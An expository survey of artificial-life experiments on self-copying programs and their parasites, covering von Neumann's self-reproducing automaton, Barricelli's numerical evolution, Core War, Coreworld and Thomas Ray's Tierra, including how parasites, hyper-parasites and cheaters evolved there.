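# Spontaneous Replicators and Parasites in Artificial Life Experiments

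## What replicators and parasites are, and how programs can be either

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, especially reproduction and evolution, in computers and other man-made systems. Since the 1950s, researchers have built computer worlds in which small programs copy themselves, compete for memory and processor time, and exploit one another. In some of these worlds, a person wrote the first self-copying program, and programs that exploit others evolved from it. In others, self-copying programs arose from random code. Both kinds of experiment are relevant to whether self-copying programs could arise in a large computing system whose owner never wanted them, and whether parasites would follow.

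*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The agency could be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could allow many independent agents with their own goals to exist under it. The question of whether uninvited replicators could trouble a civilization is simplest in this case, and the answer depends first on what a replicator is and what it needs.

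### Replicators, parasites and hyper-parasites

A replicator is a pattern that causes more copies of itself to be made. A bacterium, for example, takes in nutrients, duplicates its DNA and other contents, and splits in two. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term, defined it more loosely as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). That definition would include a page on a photocopier, which does nothing to bring about its copies. The narrower definition is more useful for programs because it covers only code whose own execution leads to more of the same code.

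No replicator can copy itself unaided. Genes need complicated molecular machinery to replicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and programs need a processor. A parasite is a replicator that multiplies by using the copying machinery or resources of another replicator, so needing help is not enough to make something a parasite. Viruses are the standard example of parasites, because they cannot replicate outside a living cell.

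A hyper-parasite is a replicator that exploits parasites. Some viruses do this to other viruses, and Duponchel and Fischer (2019) describe how in *Viva lavidaviruses! Five features of virophages that parasitize giant DNA viruses*. A giant virus that infects an amoeba builds a "factory" inside the cell, a structure of several hundred viral proteins that assembles new virus particles. Sputnik, a much smaller virus that parasitizes the giant virus, probably enters the amoeba attached to it, and Sputnik's genome then reaches the factory. Sputnik's genes carry the same start and stop signals as some of the giant virus's genes, so the giant virus's machinery apparently reads them as its own. In one experiment described in *A Student's Guide to Giant Viruses Infecting Small Eukaryotes*, Sputnik cut the yield of infective giant virus by about 70 percent, and more of the amoebae survived.

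A parasite need not harm its host, however. Zamilon, a relative of Sputnik, also depends on a giant virus but does not affect that virus's replication, according to Duponchel and Fischer. Zamilon is still a parasite in the sense used for programs because it depends on the virus. Programs that borrow a neighbor's code are parasites for the same reason, even if their only effect on the neighbor is to take up room.

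### How a program copies itself

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a small number. The processor treats some of these numbers as machine instructions, which are simple commands such as "add these two values", "copy the contents of this cell to that one" or "jump to another place in the program". An instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. The processor repeatedly fetches the instruction at that address, carries it out and moves the pointer on by one cell, unless the instruction is a jump, which sends the pointer elsewhere. When many programs share one processor, the operating system runs each in turn for a short period called a time slice. If the slices are short enough, the programs run more or less at the same time.

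On ordinary machines, the same number in memory acts as a command when the instruction pointer lands on it and as data when another instruction copies it. A program can therefore read its own code and write it elsewhere. The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction self-copying program for Tierra, an artificial computer he designed for digital evolution. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the program first searches memory for two marker patterns, which give it the addresses of its own beginning and end. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length and reserves a free block of that size. It then copies its code into the block in a loop, one instruction at a time. A final command gives the block its own instruction pointer, so the copy runs as a second program.

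A parasite has no copying loop of its own, but it can set its own address and length in the processor's working registers and send its instruction pointer into a neighbor's loop. The loop copies whatever the registers point to, so it copies the parasite. When a foreign pointer enters a hyper-parasite's loop, the hyper-parasite's code resets the registers so that the foreign program's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite.

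Whether a program can be a replicator or a parasite depends on the medium, meaning the memory, the instruction set and the rules by which programs interact. In Tierra, a program may read and execute its neighbors' code but may not overwrite it. Another medium could allow all three actions or forbid them all. A soup is a population of programs that share a medium and can affect one another.

### Von Neumann's description and its two uses

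There is an old argument that machines should not be able to reproduce at all. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of its product, plus the means of carrying out the description, so it ought to be more complicated than anything it makes. A machine that builds itself would seem to need a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this in lectures of the late 1940s, which appeared after his death. The scheme that von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, set out has three parts and a tape:

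- The constructor A takes a coded description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B takes φ(X) and turns it into two copies of φ(X), without interpreting it.
- The controller C runs B, then runs A on one of the copies, then attaches the remaining copy to the new machine X and releases the pair.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Starting from (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), the copier doubles the description, the constructor uses up one copy to build a second A + B + C, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The offspring is identical to what the process started with, but the parent has lost its description. If B makes three copies instead of two, both machines end up with one. The description serves once as instructions and once as data for copying, and since B copies it without interpreting it,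 it never has to contain a description of itself. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C for an arbitrary X before choosing this one.

The scheme also allows for evolution. The machine can carry a further device D, which can be anything, with D included in the description. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D produces an offspring that carries a modified device and passes it on.

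In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin put the size of one machine in von Neumann's detailed design, including its tape, at about 200,000 cells of the grid he designed it for. They date the first working implementation, a simplified one, to 1995. They note that von Neumann did not address how such a machine might arise without a designer.

A program like Ray's needs much less, because it has no separate description. The code is the machine when it runs and the description when the loop copies it. Ray compared this to the "RNA world", an early stage of life in which the same molecules carried the genetic information and did the chemical work. Copying this way takes only a few dozen instructions or fewer, which is short enough that one can at least ask how often such a program would arise by chance.

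### Copying that does not count

Something can spread without replicating in an interesting sense. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye in water. The color ends up everywhere, but nobody would call the dye a self-replicating organism. Von Neumann faced the same difficulty with growing crystals, so he proposed counting something as self-reproducing only if it can also undergo changes that its offspring inherit.

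Cotler and colleagues define replicators differently. They require, at minimum, a bounded pattern that goes through a sequence of states over at least two time steps and produces arbitrarily many copies, each of which goes through the same sequence. A spreading patch of uniform color doesn't qualify, because nothing happens inside it. But they don't require heredity, so a pattern could qualify and still be unable to evolve.

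Computing has an equivalent of the dye: a single instruction that writes itself into the next memory cell. It can fill an entire memory, so it is a replicator by the plain definition, but it has almost no internal structure that could vary. Whether it deserves as much attention as a program with a copying loop is a matter of judgment, and that judgment affects how to read reports that replicators have arisen from random code. A computer powerful enough to carry out any computation does not necessarily permit the more interesting kind of replicator. Cotler and colleagues constructed such a medium and proved that nothing in it can meet even their minimum condition.

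### Selection without a goal

Natural selection requires little beyond replicators that vary. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, without reference to genes or even to organisms: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects reproduction (heredity), and different types survive and reproduce at different rates. The copying need not be exact, since it can be enough that offspring tend to resemble their parents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

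Programs in a soup can meet all three conditions. Copying errors supply variation, a copy inherits its parent's instructions, and some sequences of instructions copy faster or last longer than others. No one has to score the programs or give them a goal. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with random code that used no fitness function, which is a formula for rating programs and deciding which to keep. Competition for space and running time determined which programs survived.

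Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster. But scarcity can drive the slower type extinct. Suppose that one program doubles its numbers every 400 instructions and another every 800, and that each type starts from a single copy. After each program has had time for 8,000 instructions, the fast type has doubled 20 times and the slow type 10 times, which gives about a million copies against about a thousand. The ratio is 1,024 to 1 whether or not memory is limited. In general, with growth rates r₁ and r₂, the share p of the faster type changes as dp/dt = (r₁ − r₂)p(1 − p) in both cases. With unlimited memory, the slow type keeps growing in number even as its share shrinks. If the memory holds only 1,000 programs, and the system makes room by deleting programs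 at random, the slow type is down to roughly one copy and about to vanish.

Ray observed that self-copying programs would quickly fill a memory of fixed size and lock it up, so Tierra's operating system starts removing programs once the memory is 80 percent full. In the soups of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the number of programs never changes, so a new copy can only appear by overwriting another program.

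If every program gets an equal time slice, short programs have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. A program that loses its own copying loop becomes shorter. It can't reproduce alone, but as a parasite using a nearby program's loop, it can reproduce faster than that program.

### Appearance, takeover and parasitism

The evidence from artificial life only makes sense if we distinguish three events: a replicator appears in material that could not copy itself, it takes over most of the soup, and parasites evolve that live off it. Von Neumann remarked that living things are wildly improbable arrangements of parts, but that if one ever occurs by accident, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply", and there will be many. He added an important proviso, that the surroundings must be reasonable.

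A replicator can appear without taking over. A new one exists as a single copy, and neighboring code or a random mutation may destroy it before it multiplies. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one hand-written replicator in a soup of random programs, it took over in only 22 percent of runs within the time they allowed. Replicators may also spread easily in a system where they don't arise on their own. In soups that ran SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, hand-written replicators spread quickly and often, but none arose from random code, even after billions of executions.

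Only an unseeded run, which starts from random code alone, can show that replicators appear by themselves, because a seeded run starts with a working replicator. Tierra was seeded, so the parasites that evolved there are good evidence about what happens to replicators once they exist, but not about how often replicators arise. Parasites are not inevitable either, because they have nothing to borrow if programs cannot read, run or overwrite one another's code.

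If replicators appear in a large computing system at a rate of λ per unit of computing, and each has a probability q of spreading before something destroys it (its establishment probability), then N units of computing should produce about λqN takeovers, as long as takeovers are rare. The 22 percent is an estimate of q in one small medium. In the SUBLEQ soups, q was evidently high, and λ was too low for anyone to have measured.

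## Self-copying numbers and battling programs, 1953 to 1990

Experiments with self-copying patterns began about four decades before anyone got a version of von Neumann's machine running. According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, the biologist Nils Aall Barricelli loaded a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton late on March 3, 1953, with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards. He described the first runs in an Italian journal in 1954, in a paper now available in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli’s “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) describe the 1954 paper as the earliest publication on artificial life experiments they know of.

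Barricelli wanted to test the theory that life arose through symbiosis, with genes beginning as independent self-copying things that came to depend on one another. He therefore chose a rule under which no number could multiply without a different number nearby. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, a longer account from 1962, he concluded that reproduction and mutation were not enough. If numbers on a line only copy themselves and sometimes change when they collide, the fittest will survive, but they will still be plain numbers however long the process runs.

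### The copying rule

The world is a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number, and the rules produce a new row from the old one in each generation:

- A number n moves n squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative, and leaves nothing behind.
- If the square it moves to held a different number m in the old row, a second n appears m squares from where the first one started. If that square also held a different number, the step repeats.
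- If two different numbers land on the same square, the square stays empty. If two equal numbers land there, one remains.

Suppose that a row contains only a 2 on square 4 and a −1 on square 6.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 2 | | −1 | | | | |
| 1 | | | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | | |
| 2 | | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | 2 | | |
| 3 | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | 2 | | | 2 |

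The 2 moves from square 4 to square 6. That square held the −1, so a second 2 appears on square 3, one square to the left of where the first 2 started. The −1 moves to square 5, which was empty, so it makes no copy. In the next generation the 2 on square 3 meets the −1 and makes another copy, while the other 2 moves right and meets nothing. Each generation adds one more 2, and there is never more than one −1.

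If a −3 also starts on square 9, it moves to square 6, which held the −1, so a second −3 appears on square 8. The 2 also moves to square 6, where it and the first −3 cancel. That leaves a 2 on square 3, a −1 on square 5 and a −3 on square 8, which is the original arrangement moved one square to the left. The arrangement will travel forever without growing.

### Groups and their parasites

Larger groups of numbers can reproduce as a whole. In one of Barricelli's examples, scattered 5s, 1s and −3s settled within a few generations into the repeating sequence (5, −3, 1, −3, 0, −3, 1, 0), where 0 marks an empty square. Once this sequence fills the row, the rules regenerate the whole pattern five squares further right in each generation. Barricelli called such groups symbioorganisms.

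In a test by hand, Barricelli tossed two coins for each of 80 squares in a row. Two heads meant 1, two tails meant −1, and one of each meant an empty square. In this run, some collisions created new numbers instead of leaving a gap. Several unrelated groups formed within 100 generations, and Barricelli wrote that a fast computer could produce many of them in a few seconds.

These groups are spontaneous replicators in the sense that nobody wrote them and no number could multiply alone. But the rate at which they appeared is weak evidence about ordinary computers, because the rules of Barricelli's world copied the numbers, and he had picked those rules to reward association. A random program in a computer's memory has to contain its own instructions for copying.

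On its own, one of the groups from the coin-tossing run, (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0), lost its numbers one by one until none remained. When Barricelli placed it next to the simpler group (1, −1), it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its neighbor, so he called it a parasite. The host supplies different numbers for the parasite's numbers to land on, rather than a copying loop, which this world does not have.

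Parasites were common and were one of the main obstacles to longer experiments. A parasite often wiped out its host species and then died out itself.

### Stagnant worlds and Barricelli's remedies

The Princeton computer ran rows of 512 numbers in 1953, 1954 and 1956, in some cases for more than 5,000 generations. Without further measures, one primitive group would take over the whole row within a few hundred generations. Its numbers then collided only with their own kind, so no new numbers arose and evolution stopped. Barricelli called this "organized homogeneity".

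Other mutation rules led to "disorganized homogeneity", a row of debris in which no group survived. Barricelli suspected that the last survivor in these worlds had been a parasite that died out after using up its hosts. New groups occasionally formed in the debris by chance, but something always destroyed them promptly. In the terms of the previous section, the rate of appearance λ was above zero and the establishment probability q was close to zero.

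Barricelli responded by making the worlds less uniform. He applied different mutation rules to different stretches of a row and slightly different reproduction rules to parallel worlds. Every 200 or 500 generations, two worlds exchanged a segment of 50 to 100 numbers, so a world that had become uniform received numbers from another.

With these measures, evolution continued for thousands of generations. In the 1956 run, a family of groups grew more complex until its repeating unit was 72 numbers long, and mutation replaced every number in it several times. Barricelli put the version from generation 5,000 into the same row as its relative from generation 1,800, and the later version took over the entire row by about the 25th generation. This is decent evidence of adaptation, although only to the rules of that world. Barricelli admitted that he did not fully understand why the method worked.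 Later attempts usually failed unless they reused the same combination of rules.

By the end of the run only this one family was left, and no unrelated groups were forming. Barricelli explained that new groups had no chance against the far more competitive old ones. Many replicators had arisen early on, but an observer who saw only generation 5,000 might conclude that a replicator had arisen just once, by accident. If Barricelli's explanation holds generally, a medium already full of well-adapted replicators is a poor place to look for new ones.

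### The experiments repeated in 2026

Barricelli's papers contain pictures and descriptions but few measurements. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt the number worlds during a workshop in Copenhagen. They started some of them with 10 random numbers in the middle of a ring of 256 squares and ran them for 512 generations under the rule that different numbers cancel when they collide. The numbers spread and organized into dense, repeating patterns. The population grew gradually from sparse starts but collapsed suddenly from dense ones, since crowded numbers collide more often. A two-dimensional version also produced repeating patterns that spread.

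This confirms that order appears readily from a few random numbers, but not the more interesting claims, because Ashford and colleagues did not track stable groups and only proposed a test of Barricelli's observation that damaged groups repair themselves. In an abstract for a follow-up paper in *Symbiogenesis*, Ashford, Sakallioglu and colleagues (2026) go further, presenting the results as confirmation that symbiosis, rather than replication or mutation alone, both starts self-replication and sustains open-ended evolution.

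The workshop's one controlled comparison only weakly supports that. It used strands built from four letters, modeled on DNA, with 50 runs under each of two conditions. Repeated sequences of six to eight letters stayed rare when strands could only grow longer, but became common when strands could also pair with matching letters, merge and split. Because pairing and splitting are already a way of copying, the comparison shows how copying affects a population of strands but does not show how copying starts.

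*Barricelli translation and commentary submitted* (Taylor, 2026) describes a second reconstruction of the simulation, written in C++, that regenerates the figures of the 1954 paper.

### Darwin and Core War

The next line of work began with Darwin, a game that Victor Vyssotsky, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris devised at Bell Labs in 1961. Players wrote small programs that competed in a shared region of a computer's memory. A supervising program, the umpire, gave each program turns. A program could call the umpire to inspect a memory location, claim free space for a copy of itself, or kill an opponent it had found. The last player with surviving programs won.

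The columnist A. K. Dewdney introduced a similar game, Core War, to readers of *Scientific American* in 1984. Two programs share a circular memory called the core and take turns executing one instruction each. They are written in Redcode, a simplified machine language, and the goal is to make the other program crash, usually by overwriting part of it. The shortest entry, the Imp, is the one-instruction copier described earlier, written MOV 0 1 in Redcode. On the Imp's next turn, the new copy runs and copies itself to the next address.

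People wrote every program in these games, and the rules included no mutation. Programs copied themselves as a tactic, to give an opponent more to destroy. But Core War already let programs read, run and overwrite one another, so it was natural to ask what would happen if the code could change at random.

Ray judged conventional machine code too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change to a working program breaks it, and selection needs some variants that work about as well as the original. In Redcode, for example, instructions refer to other cells by numerical distance, so a loop starts in the wrong place if the distance in a jump is off by one. In a core of 8,000 cells, an instruction with two such numbers has 64 million possible pairs of values, and very few of them will work in the surrounding program. Ray therefore gave Tierra a small instruction set without numerical addresses.

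### Coreworld

The physicist Steen Rasmussen and colleagues tried evolving Redcode in a system called Coreworld. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) gave an early account of the system, and papers in 1990 and 1991 also described it. The core is a ring of cells, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction, chosen at random at the start. Up to 220 instruction pointers run at once, and an instruction can only reach cells within a fixed distance.

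The three most important instructions are MOV, SPL and DAT. MOV copies the contents of one cell to another, with a small chance of writing a random instruction instead. SPL creates an additional pointer, which starts another piece of code running. DAT removes any pointer that reaches it. New pointers also occasionally appear at random, which keeps the core active.

Executing an instruction uses energy from nearby cells. Each cell stores a fraction of the energy one instruction needs and gains a fixed amount, Δr, per update, up to a maximum. An instruction runs only if the cells within a radius R of it together hold enough energy. With R = 2, an instruction can draw on five cells. If each gains 0.02 per update, the five together gain 0.1, which is enough for only one instruction every ten updates. Rasmussen and colleagues called worlds with a low energy supply deserts and those with a high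 supply jungles.

Deserts produced little except simple loops and instructions that jumped to themselves. Jungles could end the same way. In one that started from random code, 212 of the 220 possible pointers were stuck on instructions that pointed to themselves after 435,000 updates. Other jungles produced dense clusters of code that SPL instructions kept supplied with pointers.

According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' summary of the Coreworld papers, replicators made of just two instructions, MOV and SPL, often spread through the core. This is about as small as a self-sustaining copier can be in this system, because MOV copies the code and SPL creates a pointer to run the copy.

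Rasmussen and colleagues also placed a more complex replicator in some of the cores, an eight-instruction program that copied itself in a loop, taking 18 updates per cycle. It did worse, accumulating copying errors until it died out. Its length partly explains this. If each copied instruction has probability p of being wrong, a program of n instructions copies perfectly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 10 percent, that is 81 percent for two instructions and 43 percent for eight.

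In Coreworld every mutation yields a legal instruction, but Rasmussen and colleagues observed that almost any mutation greatly changed what an instruction and its neighbors did together. This brittleness made the errors worse. Programs from Core War tournaments also died out in the noisy core.

Before the failed replicator collapsed, it scattered copying loops around the core, and some of these, after mutation, multiplied other instructions. In jungles that began this way, stationary clusters of 20 to 100 instructions often formed after tens of thousands of updates. The clusters were robust because many pointers ran through them at once. These runs were seeded, but Rasmussen and colleagues believed that a suitably biased mixture of random instructions would have had the same effect.

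By 1990, experiments with program worlds suggested that simple copiers arise easily but that replicators able to evolve do not. The copiers that spread in Coreworld had only two instructions to vary, while the longer program had more room for improvement but could not preserve itself. Barricelli's groups were a partial exception because they evolved, but copying was built into the laws of their world. The 1954 paper was still obscure when artificial life became a recognized field in the 1980s.

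## Tierra: parasites and hyper-parasites from one ancestor

The longer replicator in Coreworld died out before it could evolve into anything better. Thomas Ray avoided this problem by writing a replicator by hand and building a medium around it. He wanted to imitate the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared, rather than the origin of life. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, recall that Ray first wrote the replicator in the machine language of Intel processors. He moved it to Tierra in the fall of 1989 and based the instruction set on what the replicator needed, which was 27 of the 32 instructions.

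### The medium

Tierra's memory, the soup, held 60,000 instructions in most of Ray's runs. Each instruction is five bits long, so there are only 32 possible instructions. Redcode has about 10¹¹ by Ray's count, because its instructions, unlike Tierra's, contain numbers. To produce the number 4, a Tierran program sets a register to 0, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the result left twice, doubling it each time.

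Jumps therefore find their targets with templates instead of addresses. Templates are short patterns built from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. When a program executes a jump followed by 0001, the system searches outward for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and execution continues just after it. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the system records an error and ignores the jump. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind to each other by matching shapes rather than by location. Code can shift or change length without breaking its jumps, but a jump can also land in a different program.

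Each program has its own processor and its own block of memory, and it can reserve one further block for its offspring. Only writing to these blocks is restricted. Most of what evolved in Tierra depended on programs being free to run their neighbors' code. (Avida, a later system modeled on Tierra, gave each program private memory.)

Two parts of the operating system, the slicer and the reaper, control how long programs run and when they die. The slicer goes around the soup, giving each program processor time proportional to ℓˢ, where ℓ is the program's length and the experimenter chooses s. With s = 0, every program gets the same time, which favors short programs. With s = 1, a program twice as long gets twice the time, so length gives no advantage.

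The reaper removes programs when memory runs short. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper takes whichever program is at the top. A program moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore tends to remove defective programs early. It frees a removed program's memory but doesn't erase the code, so other programs may still run it.

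Mutations come mostly from flipped bits. The system flips one bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the copying rate, roughly 3 to 8 percent of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding 2 to a register instead of 1.

### The ancestor

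Every run began with one copy of the same program, which Ray wrote to debug the simulator, with no thought of helping it evolve. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1992) lists all its instructions, numbered 0 to 79.

| Instructions | Function |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Template 1111, which marks the beginning |
| 4–22 | Find both ends of the program and calculate its length |
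| 23–39 | Reserve memory, call the copy procedure, release the offspring, and repeat |
| 40–43 | Template 1100, which marks the copy procedure |
| 44–74 | Copy procedure |
| 75–78 | Template 1110, which marks the end |
| 79 | Filler, to separate the program from the next one |

The copy procedure uses three registers, which hold the address of the next instruction to copy, the address to copy it to, and the number of instructions left to copy. Each pass through the loop executes about ten instructions to copy one. Nothing in the procedure refers to the program it belongs to, so a parasite can use it.

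The ancestor needs 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. After about 400,000 instructions, or two minutes on Ray's laptop, the soup held about 375 copies and the reaper started killing programs.

### One flipped bit

The template 1100 marks the copy procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the program. They differ only in the third digit, which is instruction 42 in the copy procedure's template. If a mutation changes that instruction from 0 to 1, the program has two end markers. The search for the end runs forward and stops at the first one, so it returns address 44, just after the altered template. The program then adds one for the filler instruction, subtracts its starting address, and calculates its length as 45 instead of 80.

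The parent then reserves 45 cells and copies instructions 0 to 44 into them. The offspring can measure itself and reserve memory but has no copy procedure. Because it inherits the altered template, it measures its own length correctly, and its offspring will also be 45 instructions long.

This program cannot reproduce alone. When it calls the copy procedure, the system searches for 1100. The program no longer contains 1100, so the search continues into neighboring programs. If a copy procedure is within range, the short program's processor runs it, copies the short program, and returns to the short program's own code. Ray's listing implies that the 80-instruction mutant had already reproduced this way, since it had lost its 1100 too.

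Ray pointed out that the parasite does not directly harm the host. The parasite uses its own processor time, and the host can run the same code whenever its turn comes. But the parasite copies only 45 instructions, so it multiplies faster if all programs get equal time, and its offspring take up memory that the host's offspring could have used.

The mutation rates give an estimate of how soon this parasite should appear. A copying error flips a given bit of a given instruction about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes a little over 800 executed instructions, so this error should occur about once every 4 to 10 million instructions. Random flips elsewhere in the soup should make the parasite appear sooner. This fits Ray's observation that parasites typically begin to appear within the first few million instructions. Standish (2002), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, analyzed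 a later run in which a 45-instruction program appeared after about 2 million.

Parasites evolved this easily partly because of the ancestor's layout. Ray hadn't planned for them, but he had written the copy procedure as a separate unit that any program could call, and had given it a marker that differed from the end marker by one bit. With a different layout, the first parasite might have required many mutations. Parasites also evolved in Thearling and Ray's runs with other ancestors, which used two processors each, although these were closely modeled on the first one.

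### From immunity to cheating

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. Ray tested this by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two copies of a 79-instruction program. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, but when the host was the ancestor, both types survived indefinitely. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs often dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

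Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions did spread. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. In a test, it coexisted with the resistant host. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so its success depended on the specific change, not just the extra length.

Hyper-parasites took over the parasite's processor. Ray's example is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. Its copy procedure ends with a jump into its own reproduction loop, whereas the ancestor's returns to the caller. A parasite's processor that enters the procedure therefore never returns to the parasite's code. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy. When the captured processor runs the measuring code, it loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into its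 registers, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite.

Parasites have to call a neighbor's copy procedure to reproduce, so they could not avoid the hyper-parasites, which drove them to extinction. Once the soup consisted mostly of close relatives, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups. Ray called these programs social. One of them, 61 instructions long, returns to its measuring code by jumping to a template at the end of a program instead of one at the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbor's tail, and execution continues past the neighbor's end into the beginning of the original program. Without such a neighbor, the jump fails.

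The social programs probably benefited from being small. They were 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates had shrunk from four instructions to three. Only eight templates of that length are possible, and Ray suggested that catching each other's jumps helped the programs work with so few.

Programs as short as 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters or hyper-hyper-parasites, could exploit this arrangement. When a cheater lay between two social programs, execution passed through it on the way from one to the other. The cheater loaded its own address and length into the registers, then transferred control to the next social program at a point after the measuring step. That program's code then copied the cheater.

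The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, according to Ray, which would be three or four days on the laptop. He worked out the mechanisms by reading the evolved code, so they are well established. It is less clear how regularly the sequence recurs, because he described examples of each stage but not how many runs reached it.

Programs evolved to exploit the operating system as well as each other. In a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that reserved 72 cells for each offspring. Processor time in that run was proportional to the memory a program held, so the 36 empty cells doubled the program's share of it. The program's copying loop had also evolved to copy three instructions per pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. It executed six instructions for each one copied, compared with the ancestor's ten.

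### Host and parasite populations

To study how the types affected one another's numbers, Ray switched mutation off. Some evolution still occurred when parasites were present, because they copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between programs. Ray thought they probably couldn't tell living programs from dead or half-copied ones. To stop the remaining evolution, he also required every offspring to be identical to its parent.

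With s below 1, which favors short programs, the populations of the 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor went through repeated cycles. The parasites multiplied faster and crowded out their hosts. As hosts became scarce, more of the parasites were too far from a copy procedure to use it. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, followed by the parasites. Ray compared this to the Lotka–Volterra cycles of ecology, in which predator and prey numbers rise and fall in turn.

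Another experiment began with 20 types of host, each of a different length. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. Ray then restarted the same community with the 45-instruction parasite added, and 16 types survived, including the parasite. He suggested that the parasite acted as a keystone species, one whose presence allows many others to persist. The difference is large, but it comes from a single comparison, and Ray did not show how the parasite protected the longer hosts.

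Even between hosts, the shorter program did not always eliminate the longer one. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions settled into a stable cycle in which neither died out. The 79-instruction program took about 6 million instructions to eliminate a 93-instruction program. It took less than 1 million to eliminate an 89-instruction program, because the 89-instruction program needed about 40 percent more instructions than normal to copy itself.

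Ray also cut the ancestor into two overlapping parts, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce only together, each using code from the other. By the definition used here, each is a parasite of the other, and neither is harmed. Ray didn't know whether such pairs had ever evolved on their own.

### Whether novelty ran out

Ray concluded from these results that it is "rather easy to create life". The results show that a working replicator in a suitable medium can quickly give rise to parasites, but not how easily such a replicator arises. Ray also acknowledged that he did not know which features of Tierra had made evolution possible, because his first attempt had worked.

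The longest-running criticism is that Tierra stops producing anything new. When short programs had the advantage, for example, the replicators in each run shrank to a certain size and then shrank no further. The smallest replicator Ray saw had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. In other runs, the replicators stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, so they must have reached designs that no small mutation could improve.

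Programs could grow when length carried no penalty. In several long runs with s = 1, replicators of about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million. Growth made accurate copying harder, as in Coreworld. At Tierra's copying error rates, about 92 to 97 percent of copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with only 37 to 67 percent for a 1,000-instruction program. Two communities died out after their programs grew to 700 to 1,400 instructions, and Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted".

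Standish asked whether the longer programs were also more complex. His measure is C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω, where ℓ is the length of a program and ω is the number of programs of that length that behave the same way. If every instruction in an 80-instruction program is essential, ω is 1 and C is 80. If 20 of the 80 could be replaced by any other instruction, ω is 32²⁰ and C is 60. He judged whether programs behaved alike by running them against one another in pairs, and in this way sorted the programs produced by a run of 6 billion instructions into 26 types.

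Programs in that run grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity score of 70, higher than any other type. One program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long but scored only 34, so most of its code made no difference to its behavior.

In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish (2006) varied s between 0.9 and 1, with runs of up to 10 billion instructions. The best result was a program at s = 0.96 that reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity. But it appeared within the first 50 million instructions, and after 4.1 billion only simple programs arose. Standish called this a small pilot study. He also noted that the complexity of the whole community may matter more than that of its members, and nobody had a good way to measure that.

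These findings agree with a broader 1998 survey by Mark Bedau and colleagues, who devised a statistical test for evolution that never stops producing novelty. As Maley reports in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), they argued that no known artificial system matched the fossil record. Maley built toy models that passed the test but weren't very impressive, so failing it is more informative than passing it, which may not mean much.

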